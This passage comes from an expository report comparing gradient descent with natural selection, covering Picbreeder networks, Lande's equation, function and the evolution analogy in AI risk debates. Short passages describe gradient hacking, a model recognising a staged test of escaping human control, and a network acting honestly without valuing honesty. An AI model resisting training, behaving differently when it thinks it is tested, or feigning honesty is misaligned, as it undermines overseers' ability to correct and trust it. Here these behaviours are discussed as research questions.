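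The neuron pictures are better evidence than Do and colleagues' numerical score. The score is meant to measure the share of weights that can change without making the object unrecognisable, so a weight that does nothing would improve the network's score. In their printed prompt, they also ask the judge, a vision-language model, whether the picture has changed meaningfully, which seems to be the reverse of what the score is meant to measure.

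Changing the loss can help too. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly with a second network alongside, which they call a unified factored organizer. In one version, it compresses each neuron's picture to two numbers and tries to rebuild the picture from them. Training then minimises

picture error + λ × rebuilding error

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so the main network can lower its loss by making its neurons more regular. In successful runs they were much more symmetric than without the second term, but the results varied with the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate.

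The team includes Stanley and Joel Lehman, who both worked on the skull paper. That paper suggested that search without a fixed target might be the key to good organisation. The new results are evidence that such search isn't essential, but they don't show that a penalty gives everything breeding gave. The second term directly rewards regular neuron pictures, so their regularity is partly due to that reward.

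| Experiment | Method | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder | Selection by people | None fixed | Organised neurons and meaningful sweeps |
| Kumar and colleagues | Gradients | Copy a picture | Patchwork neurons and distorted sweeps |
| Woolley and Stanley | Selection without people | Copy a picture | Larger networks than the originals |
| Earle and colleagues | Selection by AI models | Familiar objects | Smooth sweeps without clear meanings |
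| Do and colleagues | Gradients, with evolved wiring or pruning | Copy a picture | Partly organised neurons |
| Sheppard and colleagues | Gradients, with a penalty | Copy a picture | More regular neurons in some runs |

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that the choice between selection and gradients explains the whole difference. They don't separate the effect of having no target from the effect of human taste. To separate them, people would have to breed images towards a given picture, using the same software. Breeding networks by random choices would show how much NEAT's gradual growth contributes without human taste.

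The choice of pictures may also be a problem. Kumar and colleagues analysed a skull, a butterfly and an apple, while the Picbreeder records that Earle and colleagues used contain 9,758 published images. An earlier study had found that well-separated controls were common in Picbreeder networks, so these three are probably not unusual. But every target came from a small evolved network, so a compact way to draw it must exist, which may not be true of an ordinary photograph. Do and colleagues found some symmetric neurons in networks that drew a cat and a car, but their method worked less well on a butterfly with a detailed background.

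### Regular neurons and faster learning

Organisation would matter more if it helped networks with cases they hadn't seen. The skull image can't test this, since the trained network saw every pixel. Sheppard and colleagues therefore tested their method on division modulo 97, which is closely related to the modular addition task. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 problems and counted the training steps until they got at least 99% of the other half right.

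With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps. Adding the penalty to the attention weights cut this to 8,000 in the best version. Without weight decay, the same version cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of its eight runs never succeeded. Each step takes more computation with the penalty because the second network needs training too.

Some of the benefit may have little to do with learning what good organisation looks like. In one version, a second network with fixed random weights still cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, so forcing the transformer's activations into a few dimensions may itself be useful. In another version, though, fixed random weights stopped seven of the eight runs from learning the task in time.

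All eight runs eventually solved the unseen problems, with or without the weight decay penalty. Sheppard and colleagues show neurons from a run with weight decay, and these had developed regular patterns. So ordinary training towards a fixed objective can produce an organised network, given enough time and a suitable task.

### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole skull image to everything a language model can do, not to a single generated picture. If a network can draw every pixel correctly with fractured mechanisms, a language model might also answer a huge range of questions correctly with fractured mechanisms. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee good organisation, though the skull example doesn't establish whether real language models are fractured.

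Kumar and colleagues' first evidence comes from GPT-3. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 every time. They conclude that it used different procedures for the two sums. But GPT-3 could also have produced this result if it had one procedure for adding and sometimes passed it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 answered correctly for both kinds of object.

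Another example has a similar weakness. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. When it replaced "I" with "you", it also changed the next word, "am", which had become ungrammatical. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that grammar and instruction-following are entangled. But the two tasks aren't quite equivalent, because a list of numbers has no grammar to preserve.

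Failures of this kind haven't disappeared. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5's performance on instruction-following fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompts that didn't affect their meaning. Fracture would explain this, but so would other faults. When a newer model stops making a mistake, it could still be fractured, as the skull example shows. Behaviour alone can therefore suggest fracture but can hardly rule it out.

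Evidence from inside language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers near 40 and 50. Rough rules needn't be fractured, since the modular addition network also combined several inexact signals into an exact answer. A transformer trained on the board game Othello is a better example of fracture. One of its rules updated three specific squares after a certain move, where a person would use a general rule for the whole board. Vigouroux and Sharkey found a part that handles indentation in CSS but not in Python. This could also be a duplicated mechanism, or it could reflect the different uses of indentation in the two languages.

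By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same curves to compare its character count with lines of any width. Sheppard and colleagues take this and similar findings about colours and days of the week as signs of good organisation. They suggest that language models may be well organised on topics with plenty of training data and fractured on topics with little.

The amount of data is also the main reason to doubt that results from the skull networks apply to language models. A network trained on one skull image has no examples of a mouth opening or an eye closing, so nothing in its data shows that these can vary separately. A language model's training data contains the same ideas in countless combinations, and the model has to use its limited weights for all of them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might unify a network, and propose training one on two skulls, then four, then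 eight and so on. Do and colleagues trained one network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and found no organisation even after pruning. But sharing mechanisms would help a network much less with three unrelated pictures than with a thousand skulls.

Even if every neuron had a clear label, two of them could still do the same job separately in different contexts, so readable neurons wouldn't settle the question either. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. Researchers could test for this by finding and disabling the mechanism a model uses to count bricks. If the model could still count apples, it would have at least two ways of counting.

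## Whether a gradient step is a step of natural selection

The skull experiments compared what selection and gradient descent produce. The two processes can also look alike in a single step. Biologists have an equation for one generation of selection that closely resembles the training rule, and several researchers have proved that the two agree under certain conditions. But we can't tell from this match whether a trained network's parts have functions in the way that hearts and wings do.

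### Two update rules

Gradient descent changes the weights by

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande gave an equation for how selection changes a population's average traits in one generation:

Δz = Gβ

Here z lists the trait averages, such as average leg length and arm length. The selection gradient β has one slope for each trait, which measures how fast the logarithm of the population's mean fitness would rise if only that trait's average increased slightly. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries measure how much each trait varies, and its other entries measure how much two traits vary together. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls this equation "literally gradient ascent". Climbing in fitness is the same as descending in loss if the loss is minus the logarithm of fitness.

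Natural selection can move a population's average trait up a fitness slope, though no animal calculates that slope. Suppose three parents have trait values of 1, 2 and 3, leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring respectively, and pass on their values exactly. The average rises from 2 among the parents to 14/6, or 2.33, among the offspring. The variance among the parents is 2/3, and relative fitness rises by 1/2 for each unit of the trait. The product of these two numbers is 1/3, which equals the change in the average. The variance therefore acts as a learning rate, which multiplies the slope in a gradient step. If all three parents had the value 2, the variance would be zero and the average could not change, however useful a higher value would be.

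Variation can also change a trait that makes no difference to fitness. Take G = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and β = (1, 0), so that only the first trait matters:

Δz = (1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, 0.9 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0.9)

The second trait moves by 0.9 although nothing selects for it. If the traits are leg and arm length, selection for long legs also lengthens the arms, because many genes affect both. To get longer legs and unchanged arms, selection against long arms would have to be almost as strong as selection for long legs, with β = (5.26, −4.74).

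Plain gradient descent can't do this to a weight, since a weight with a slope of zero stays where it is. It can easily do it to something the network computes. Suppose a network has two weights and two outputs:

f₁ = θ₁
f₂ = 0.9θ₁ + 0.436θ₂

If the loss depends only on f₁, training changes only θ₁. Raising θ₁ by 1 raises f₁ by 1 and f₂ by 0.9, much as selection on one trait also changes genetically correlated traits in Lande's equation. The counterpart of G here is a table of how much each pair of outputs depends on the same weights. For larger networks, the match is approximate and holds only for small steps.

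So an orderly feature in a network may never have lowered the loss itself, but may have come along with another feature that did. If such a by-product later does harm, the slope of the loss with respect to it is no longer zero, and training pushes against it, much as selection would. A harmless by-product can stay, although weight decay tends to remove it if it has weights of its own. f₂ can survive weight decay because it depends on a weight that f₁ needs.

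The parallel is limited because the two tables have different sources. G describes differences between individuals, which selection can use up. The table for f₁ and f₂ describes connections within one network and doesn't depend on any other network.

### Random mutations that follow the slope

A simple kind of selection can imitate gradient descent without a population. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) start with one network and add a small random number to every weight. If the loss doesn't rise, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔL, they keep the change with probability e^(−sΔL), where s sets how strict the rule is, and otherwise go back to the old weights.

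The network 3·ReLU(2x) from the start of the report should output 9 at x = 1. Its loss there is 9, and the slope of the loss with respect to the inner weight is −18. Suppose a mutation changes that weight by +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, and s = 1. The increase lowers the loss to 8.82, so it always survives. The decrease raises the loss to 9.18 and survives about 83% of the time. On average, the weight rises by about 0.0008.

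Whitelam and colleagues proved that for very small mutations with standard deviation σ, the average change is

−(sσ²/2)∇L

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of sσ²/2. In the example it predicts a rise of 0.0009, and the agreement improves as the mutations shrink. In their simulations, the same correspondence held with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

A single run wanders because the weight in the example moves by 0.01 at a time, about twelve times its average drift. Only the average of many runs from the same starting weights follows the gradient smoothly.

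The random part of each step grows with the size of the network. If the rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step has a length of about 0.4σ however steep the slope is, which resembles a variant called clipped gradient descent. The random part has a variance of σ²/2 for each weight, so with a million weights its typical length is about 707σ, nearly 1,800 times that of the average step. Shrinking the random part to the length of the average step would require averaging roughly three million runs, whereas backpropagation finds the direction in one backward pass.

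The proof covers one network with fixed wiring. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as those that change a network's wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. NEAT, which bred the skull network, is a scheme that changes the wiring.

Grimmer accepts the mathematics but thinks it is of no use to biologists. The acceptance rule comes from the physics of particles, where s is the inverse of a temperature. Populations don't have a temperature of that kind, and nothing in the procedure reproduces.

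### Deriving optimisers from a population

Grimmer instead begins with a population whose members reproduce asexually. Each offspring differs from its parent by a random mutation that is equally likely in every direction. Fitness depends on an individual's genes and surroundings, but not on which rivals are present.

Two founders of population genetics disagreed about how such a population changes. Ronald Fisher emphasised steady selection in one large population, where chance averages out, while Sewall Wright emphasised small groups, whose averages drift at random. Grimmer proves that the two descriptions are equivalent in a population that reproduces asexually. A biologist can divide the population into any groups, follow each one separately, and recover the whole population by weighting each group by its accumulated fitness. This works because the groups never interbreed and don't affect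 one another's fitness.

If a group's members are similar enough, its average moves up the gradient of log fitness, and its variance V sets the learning rate. The group also needs the right amount of random drift. To a first approximation, the variance of that drift is

μ² − (V_next − V_now)

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each generation. If μ² is 0.04 and V stays at 0.10, the drift has a variance of 0.04. If the biologist decides to follow a narrower group, with V = 0.08, the variance of the drift rises to 0.06. The spread that the group no longer contains turns into uncertainty about where the group will be. A variance also can't be negative, so V, and with it the learning rate, can't rise by more than μ² per generation.

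Grimmer shows that, with this noise added, SGD is a valid simulation of evolution, and so are many approximations of more elaborate methods that rescale the gradient. Adam, a widely used optimiser, needs a small change to its momentum, which carries earlier steps into later ones.

Ordinary training leaves this noise out. SGD has its own randomness, from the choice of examples, but in Grimmer's terms that resembles an environment that changes between generations. The result therefore means that someone could turn a training run into a simulation of an idealised asexual population, not that existing runs already are one.

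A shared formula is also fairly weak evidence that gradient descent and natural selection are closely related. Grimmer discusses work by Steven Frank, who in 2025 fitted natural selection, gradient descent and Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities, into a single equation. Grimmer's own derivation has stricter premises, which specify how individuals reproduce and mutate. But those premises exclude sexual reproduction and competition that depends on which other individuals are present, both of which matter a great deal in animal evolution.

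### The same chemistry, trained both ways

Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov (2025), in *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks*, simulated a system that both methods can train. Its molecules bind in pairs, and the binding strengths act as weights. The task is to identify which of three chemical mixtures is present, using noisy concentrations of six input molecules. The system's answer is the output molecule that stays mostly unbound.

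In the evolutionary version, each round makes several variants with random changes to the binding strengths and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The mutations tend to weaken binding, as mutations in real molecules would. This bias acts somewhat like weight decay. It leaves fewer strong links but also makes the system less tolerant of noise.

The two methods performed almost equally well across different mixtures and noise levels, with a slight advantage for gradient descent. Tkachenko and colleagues then trained the system 20 times with each method on the same mixtures, and no two runs produced the same network. Five of the strongest links recurred in most of the gradient descent runs, but only two were constant across the evolutionary runs. Gradient descent always raised the concentration of the hidden molecules to its upper limit, while evolution left it at various lower values.

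That is roughly what noisy gradient descent would produce, and Tkachenko and colleagues compare evolution to sampling at a higher temperature. It also fits the skull experiments, in which replacing gradients with selection did not fully explain the difference in organisation. But Tkachenko and colleagues compared which links recurred, and didn't test whether either method gave its networks clearer working parts.

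### What the equations leave out

A population holds many variants at once. Grimmer illustrates this with a maze in which fitness is constant in the corridors and zero at the walls. A network following the gradient would not move in a corridor because the slope there is zero, but a population spreads along the corridors by mutation until some of its members reach the exit. Even a population in one place responds to the average fitness around it, which smooths out small dips that could trap a single network.

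Mutations also arise whether or not they help, while the direction of a gradient step is calculated before any weight changes. This avoids many failed trials and also affects which changes can spread. Selection acts on whole organisms, so in an asexual lineage a slightly harmful mutation can become common because it arose alongside a very useful one. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, so a small step would make the useful change while moving the other weight away from the harmful one. But the gradient doesn't reflect the benefit of a change that helps only once it is large, such as an entirely new connection, whereas random mutation occasionally produces such a change.

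Sex brings together useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Without it, lineages with different improvements compete, and one of those improvements may be lost. Training depends less on such mixing, because each step changes all the weights of one network, so improvements to separate parts accumulate together. Mixing genes also favours genes that work well with many others. Ordinary training never swaps parts between networks, but dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, has a similar effect. Its inventors compared it to sexual reproduction.

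Finally, the loss for a given set of weights and data is fixed, but fitness often depends on what others do. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) recounts the standard explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. As sons become common, the advantage disappears, so no number of sons is permanently best. Organisms also alter their surroundings, as beavers do with dams, which changes what selection favours next. Training comes closer to these cases when a program learns a game by playing against itself, because each improvement makes its opponent harder to beat.

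### There because of what it did

On the selected-effects account of function, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a part's function is what it did in the past that explains why it is there now. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but ancestors with hearts survived because of the pumping, so only pumping is the heart's function.

Something similar holds for a neuron in training. In 3·ReLU(2x), the slope for the inner weight is 2 times the error, times x, times the outgoing weight of 3. If the outgoing weight were zero, the neuron would have no effect on the output, and the slope for its inner weight would be zero. The loss therefore changes a neuron's incoming weights only because of the neuron's effect on the output, which is very close to what the account requires.

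The main objection to calling a gradient step natural selection is that the step selects nothing. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober described two ways to fill a room with children who all read at a certain level. A school can admit only children who already read that well, or it can teach each child. Selection resembles admission, which explains why the room contains these children but not how any of them learned to read. Gradient descent looks much more like teaching, since it changes one network rather than choosing among several.

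Neander replied that selection can do more when it is cumulative, because what survives one round determines what the next can build on. Arthur adopts her idea but drops the requirement of a population. On Arthur's account, cumulative selection needs a system whose features vary at random, whose states persist for different lengths of time, and whose present persistence resembles its recent persistence. Evolution by natural selection is then one example of cumulative selection.

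Arthur's illustration is a lock with 23 letter wheels. Guessing the whole sequence at random, once a second, would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place, it takes about ten minutes when the letters must be found in order and about a minute and a half when they can be found in any order. There is only one lock, and it never reproduces. Arthur answers those who insist that selection needs a population by saying that a diner can select a dish with only one copy of the menu. Others would keep the standard theory by counting each change to the lock as a kind of reproduction, which he thinks is unnecessary when the question is only how an unlikely sequence could arise.

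Arthur also applies the three conditions to SGD. Random batches of data vary the weights. Good weights last longer than poor ones because their slopes are shallower. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the last. Arthur admits that the variation isn't purely random, because the gradient directs it, but he thinks allowing directed variation does little harm and compares it to selective breeding. The comparison is rather generous, because breeders choose which animals reproduce but don't usually choose the mutations, whereas the gradient determines the change itself.

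Persistence is also a poor substitute for function. A ReLU neuron whose output is zero on every input gets no gradient from the loss, so without weight decay its weights never change. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state persist longer, and by that definition this neuron's weights seem very well adapted. But the neuron persists without doing anything. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about a related idea, which they apply to tumours and microbial communities. They treat persistence as a useful way to describe such systems, but not as a causal explanation that could replace Darwin's, and a selected-effects function requires a causal explanation.

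The better argument that trained weights have functions therefore relies on the slope, which depends on what a part does, and doesn't need Arthur's broader definition of selection. Someone who thinks learning from feedback can confer functions should accept that many parts of a trained network have them, and someone who requires variants that compete and reproduce should not, though both can agree on how the network came to be as it is.

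On either view, a part's selected-effects function depends on its history. If GPT-6 Astra wrote a network with the same weights, its parts would do the same things without having been trained to do them. Deleting a part shows only what it does now. Nanda and colleagues had better evidence of a selected-effects function for the circles in their addition network, because their tests during training showed that the five frequencies were already lowering the loss while the mechanism was still forming.

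### Circuits as the units of selection

Circuits inside a network might compete even if whole networks don't. *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a pseudonymous essay (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026), discusses this idea under the name "circuit Darwinism". In this view, circuits are units of selection, and the rest of the network is presumably part of their environment. In the most dramatic version, a circuit influences training in ways that protect it from being changed, which AI safety researchers call gradient hacking.

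In the modular addition network, the circular mechanism strengthened gradually over thousands of epochs and replaced the memorised answers. This seems a good example of one circuit outcompeting another, although neither made copies of itself. Selection between finished circuits would explain the eventual replacement better than the circular mechanism's gradual formation.

CarolusRenniusVitellius set out to make circuit Darwinism precise and came to doubt that it addresses the hard part of the problem. Its predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious answers don't seem consistent with one another. CarolusRenniusVitellius had regarded these definitions as details to fill in later and now thinks they are the real source of confusion, but still considers the Darwinian picture useful.

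Earlier experiments partly support this doubt. Many of the 85 XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one network must share its six hidden neurons, so there may be no definite answer to which circuit survived training. In OpenAI's sparse model, the parts of the circuit for quotation marks had 32 connections that the circuit didn't use. A change that helped with quotation marks could also alter what those connections do.

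The author tentatively proposes first finding the parts of a network that training selects together, then defining circuits from those. Finding parts that change together would not be enough, because training may be selecting only one of them. In the example with two outputs, f₂ rises by 0.9 whenever f₁ rises by 1, although the loss depends only on f₁. To test whether f₂ is also selected, researchers would have to change f₂ alone, which they can do here by adjusting θ₂, and see whether the loss changes.

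## Whether training corresponds to human evolution or to one lifetime's learning

Selection for reproduction shaped the human brain, yet people want many things that don't increase their number of descendants. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, use this as a warning about AI. They expect training to leave networks with aims that their makers didn't choose, where an aim is an outcome that a system tends to bring about in many different circumstances, whether or not it is conscious. How much we can learn about such aims from human evolution depends on whether a training run corresponds to evolution or to one lifetime's learning.

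### From ripe fruit to sucralose

Soares gave the food version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that a taste for sweet and fatty things once led people to eat healthily, but no longer did once they had invented foods like Oreos. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), cites two more of the book's examples: sucralose, a sweetener that provides no useful energy, and sex with contraception. Someone who knew only that selection favours reproduction would have found it very hard to predict either.

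Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. They point out that sperm banks have to pay their donors, even though donating can spread a donor's genes. They also think most parents would eventually accept a treatment that replaced their child's DNA with something that prevented all illness.

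They also ran an online poll, which they advise readers not to take too seriously. In it, a stranger offers, for $1, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. They count this as equal to having 21,739 children, but a child inherits only 23 of a parent's 46 chromosomes, so 43,478 would be closer. About 51% of respondents accepted at $1, and 30% accepted at $10,000.

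Some critics answer that people have done very well in evolutionary terms, since there are about 8 billion of them and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. But a population can grow because its members enjoy sex and look after their children, without anyone aiming at growth.

### The similarity that the argument needs

Elsewhere in the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and any of these preferences could get the barn painted.

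The same ambiguity can arise in a network with two weights. Suppose it rates food by

rating = w₁ × sweetness + w₂ × energy

and its training examples are ripe fruit, with sweetness and energy both 1, and leaves, with both 0. The correct ratings are 1 and 0.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Fruit | Leaves | Sucralose (sweetness 1, energy 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

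All three networks have zero loss because their loss on the training data depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Gradient descent changes both weights equally because the loss has the same slope with respect to each. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0.8, 0), it ends at (0.9, 0.1), so the network responds almost entirely to sweetness.

The argument therefore requires four things: training scores behaviour in a limited range of situations, several aims would score equally well in those situations, those aims lead to different behaviour in later situations, and nothing else about training reliably favours the intended aim. It doesn't require training to involve genes, offspring or a population. Human evolution is a real example in which all four conditions held.

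The last condition is the hardest to establish. Many aims fit the training data, but as the two starting points show, we can't infer from this how likely training is to produce each one.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that evolution and training are structured differently. An animal is born with a brain that its genes helped to wire. It learns throughout its life, but the changes to its brain's connections are lost when it dies. Differences in reproduction slightly shift which genes are common, and the next generation starts learning again. Pope estimated that a brain updating itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for one step of evolution.

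Training has no such pair of loops. Each gradient step changes the weights that the finished network will use, and the next step starts from the result. Pope thinks training is more like learning inside one brain, which also changes connections as it goes.

An ancestral human's brain and a modern human's brain each learned from its own surroundings, so in machine-learning terms they are two training runs on different data. Comparing them therefore reveals little about how one trained network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

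A person also learns to seek out ice cream within their own lifetime, when they eat it and the sugar and fat activate the brain's reward circuits. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope's reply to an interview with Yudkowsky, adds that there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against wanting it. Developers, however, can penalise behaviour they don't want. In the two-weight network, for example, adding sucralose to the training data with a correct rating of 0 leaves only one solution, (0, 1).

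That remedy works only if the developers think of sucralose. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book, points out that developers can observe an AI in a very wide range of settings, including ones designed to provoke failures. Defenders of the book answer that developers can't safely test one important setting, a real opportunity to act outside human control. A capable model might also recognise a staged opportunity as a test. This is a serious reply, and it doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution.

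### Whether the human case is evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, thought Pope had dismissed the evidence from human evolution too completely. He argued that if people consciously maximised their genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least a little worrying.

Pope answered that such people are close to impossible on his understanding of how learning works. The disagreement is easier to see with Bayes's rule, which he also used. Let T be a general tendency for training-like processes to produce unintended aims, and H the mismatch between human aims and genetic fitness:

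new odds of T = old odds × P(H given T) / P(H given no T)

Pope thinks evolution's two loops would have produced the mismatch even if T were false. The probability of the mismatch is then close to 1 with or without T, so observing it doesn't change the odds of T. Someone who thinks the mismatch had only an even chance without T should double those odds. Mowshowitz's principle is sound, but the absence of a reassuring result is very weak evidence when that result was unlikely either way.

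Mowshowitz also asked why the lifetime comparison should comfort anyone, since if a brain's aims depend on how it learns and what it experiences, a network's aims depend on details that developers keep changing. Pope found this baffling because he couldn't see where else a system's aims would come from. He is right that this dependence doesn't count against his comparison. But the comparison only identifies what shapes a network's aims, and developers may still shape them badly.

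Another critic disputed Pope's claims about biology. Animals influence their offspring through more than genes, including teaching, hormones in the womb, microbes and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons are active both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which might help the young copy their parents. The critic argued that nobody understands what made human culture begin to advance rapidly, so nobody can be sure that the same cause is absent from AI training.

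This matters less for the question of aims than it seems. A young monkey that copies its mother still has to learn the movement with its own brain, and her connection strengths are lost when she dies. The critic added that brains in other species have stayed mostly aligned with reproduction, which would make people an exception. But other animals haven't invented contraception, so we don't know what most of them would do with it.

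### What gradient descent corresponds to

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that evolution mostly produced an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. An online discussion, *natural selection vs gradient descent*, also separates evolution from the learning it makes possible. Natural selection acts on the brain's architecture, its starting connections and its rules for changing them. In AI, engineers choose the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule, which is usually gradient descent.

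Some of the original worry remains after this change. Suppose an engineer in evolution's place wants people to have many descendants but can design only the learning algorithm and the innate drives. She adds pain so that people avoid injury, and a liking for sweetness so that they eat fruit. Both choices are sensible, but people can still satisfy their liking for sweetness with sucralose instead of fruit. On this reading, the human case is a warning about designing rewards, which AI developers also do.

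In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman instead compares gradient descent to evolution, and what a trained model picks up from examples in its prompt to learning. The comparison has some merit. What a model picks up in one conversation doesn't change its weights, so without a separate memory it is lost when the conversation ends, as an animal's learning is lost at death. Training on text also favours networks that can learn from a passage, because the start of a document helps to predict the rest.

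Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, sides with Pope and Byrnes on the levels, although the same paper shows that an evolving lineage can follow a noisy gradient. He treats one training run as one lifetime, and changes to the starting weights θ₀ and the learning rule A between runs as evolution. Evolution then climbs

M(θ₀, A) = Σ L(θₙ)

where L is a score to be raised, unlike a loss, and the sum covers every step of learning. In his model of childhood, L is the logarithm of the probability of surviving a step, so a child who learns quickly has an advantage over one who reaches the same skill later. A gradient can therefore describe either level, and the likeness between the update rules can't settle which one training resembles. Ordinary training leaves out this outer process, apart from the changes engineers make between runs.

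The amount of data makes training look more like evolution. Grimmer estimates that a line of parents and children would hear 730 billion words in 100,000 years, at 20,000 words a day. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, while one person at that rate hears only about 146 million words in 20 years. But the line of descendants can't keep most of what it hears, because each generation's learning has to pass through teaching or a small genome. A network stores what it learns directly in its weights, as one brain stores it in its connections.

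Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* but draw a gloomier conclusion. They argue that a genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes built people who care about honesty for its own sake. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so a network could behave honestly without caring about honesty. *Human Values Are Contingent* traces friendship to the need for tribal allies. The honesty argument relies on a contrast with evolution, so Pope's objection doesn't apply to it. But it depends on a speculative account of how honesty evolved, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that biologists have no complete theory of how human values evolved.

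### Breeding dogs

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues for a third comparison. Breeders choose which behaviour to select for and where the animals live, as developers choose the loss and the data. Over about ten thousand years, people turned wolves into dogs, which have lower levels of stress hormones and respond strongly to human faces. Developers can reward whatever they like, whereas the innate rewards that guide a brain's learning are hard to change. But breeders, unlike developers, have to wait for useful variants to appear.

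*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes a similar point about the goal. The essay argues that developers who train a network to classify pictures select for the same thing throughout, so if the evolutionary comparison holds at all, the network should be more likely to do what it was selected for. A steady criterion helps when it keeps testing the right distinction. In the food example, though, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would stay tied however many more fruits and leaves were added.

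### Alexander's levels

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, set out the levels in 2026 to answer people who call language models mere next-token predictors.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Learning | Predicting what the senses will report next | Predicting the next token |
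| What learning produces | Knowledge about tigers, steps in arithmetic | Probably similar knowledge and procedures |
| How the system encodes it | Ring-like patterns of activity for location | Curves that hold a character count |

A person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or about predicting a teacher's next word, although both helped produce the ability. A monk can take a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolved under selection for reproduction. Alexander concedes that the popular comparison between reproduction and next-token prediction mixes two levels, because reproduction belongs with evolution and prediction with learning. The idea that brains learn mainly by prediction is influential but is still a theory.

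His general point doesn't depend on that theory. The objective at one level is a poor description of the mechanism at the next, as the line-breaking study showed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Pope can all agree with this. It means that training a network by rewarding X doesn't establish that the network aims at X, but it leaves open what the network does aim at.

### Evolving the starting weights

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2026) built both loops into one experiment, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They wanted to see what selection does to a network when learning happens only within each generation. Every generation went through the same steps:

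1. Each network started with inherited weights.
2. Gradient descent trained it briefly on the task.
3. The experimenters scored the trained network.
4. The best three became parents, and their offspring inherited the weights from before training, with small random changes.

Learning could therefore affect which individuals reproduced, but no offspring inherited learned weights. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect. For comparison, Midler and Pan Vazquez trained networks by gradient descent alone and by selection alone.

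The first task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Both comparison methods reached 1,000. After 2,000 generations, the network from the combined method averaged 5.3 steps, no better than an untrained network's 6.9. But across 10,000 possible positions and speeds, its pushes had almost the same distribution as those of the network trained by selection alone. It also chose the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

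The second task was to learn facts, such as that a canary can fly. Networks that learned by gradient descent alone or by selection alone separated plants from animals first, then birds from fish, then individual species. The combined method separated all the levels at once. Its loss stayed flat or rose for 4,000 generations, but its starting weights became much easier to train. Gradient descent needed 1,597 passes through the data to learn the task without any evolution, and 148 after 4,000 generations.

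The reviewers, whose reports eLife published with the unrevised paper, doubted how much of this came from selection. One asked for a control without selection that trains a network briefly, adds noise and repeats. That reviewer also found it implausible that offspring inherit every weight, and suggested evolving networks on many tasks instead of one. The other reviewer pointed to work going back to Hinton and Nowlan in 1987 that had combined evolution and learning without passing on learned weights. The results also seemed to depend heavily on the settings, since each generation received 100 passes of training and the final networks needed 148.

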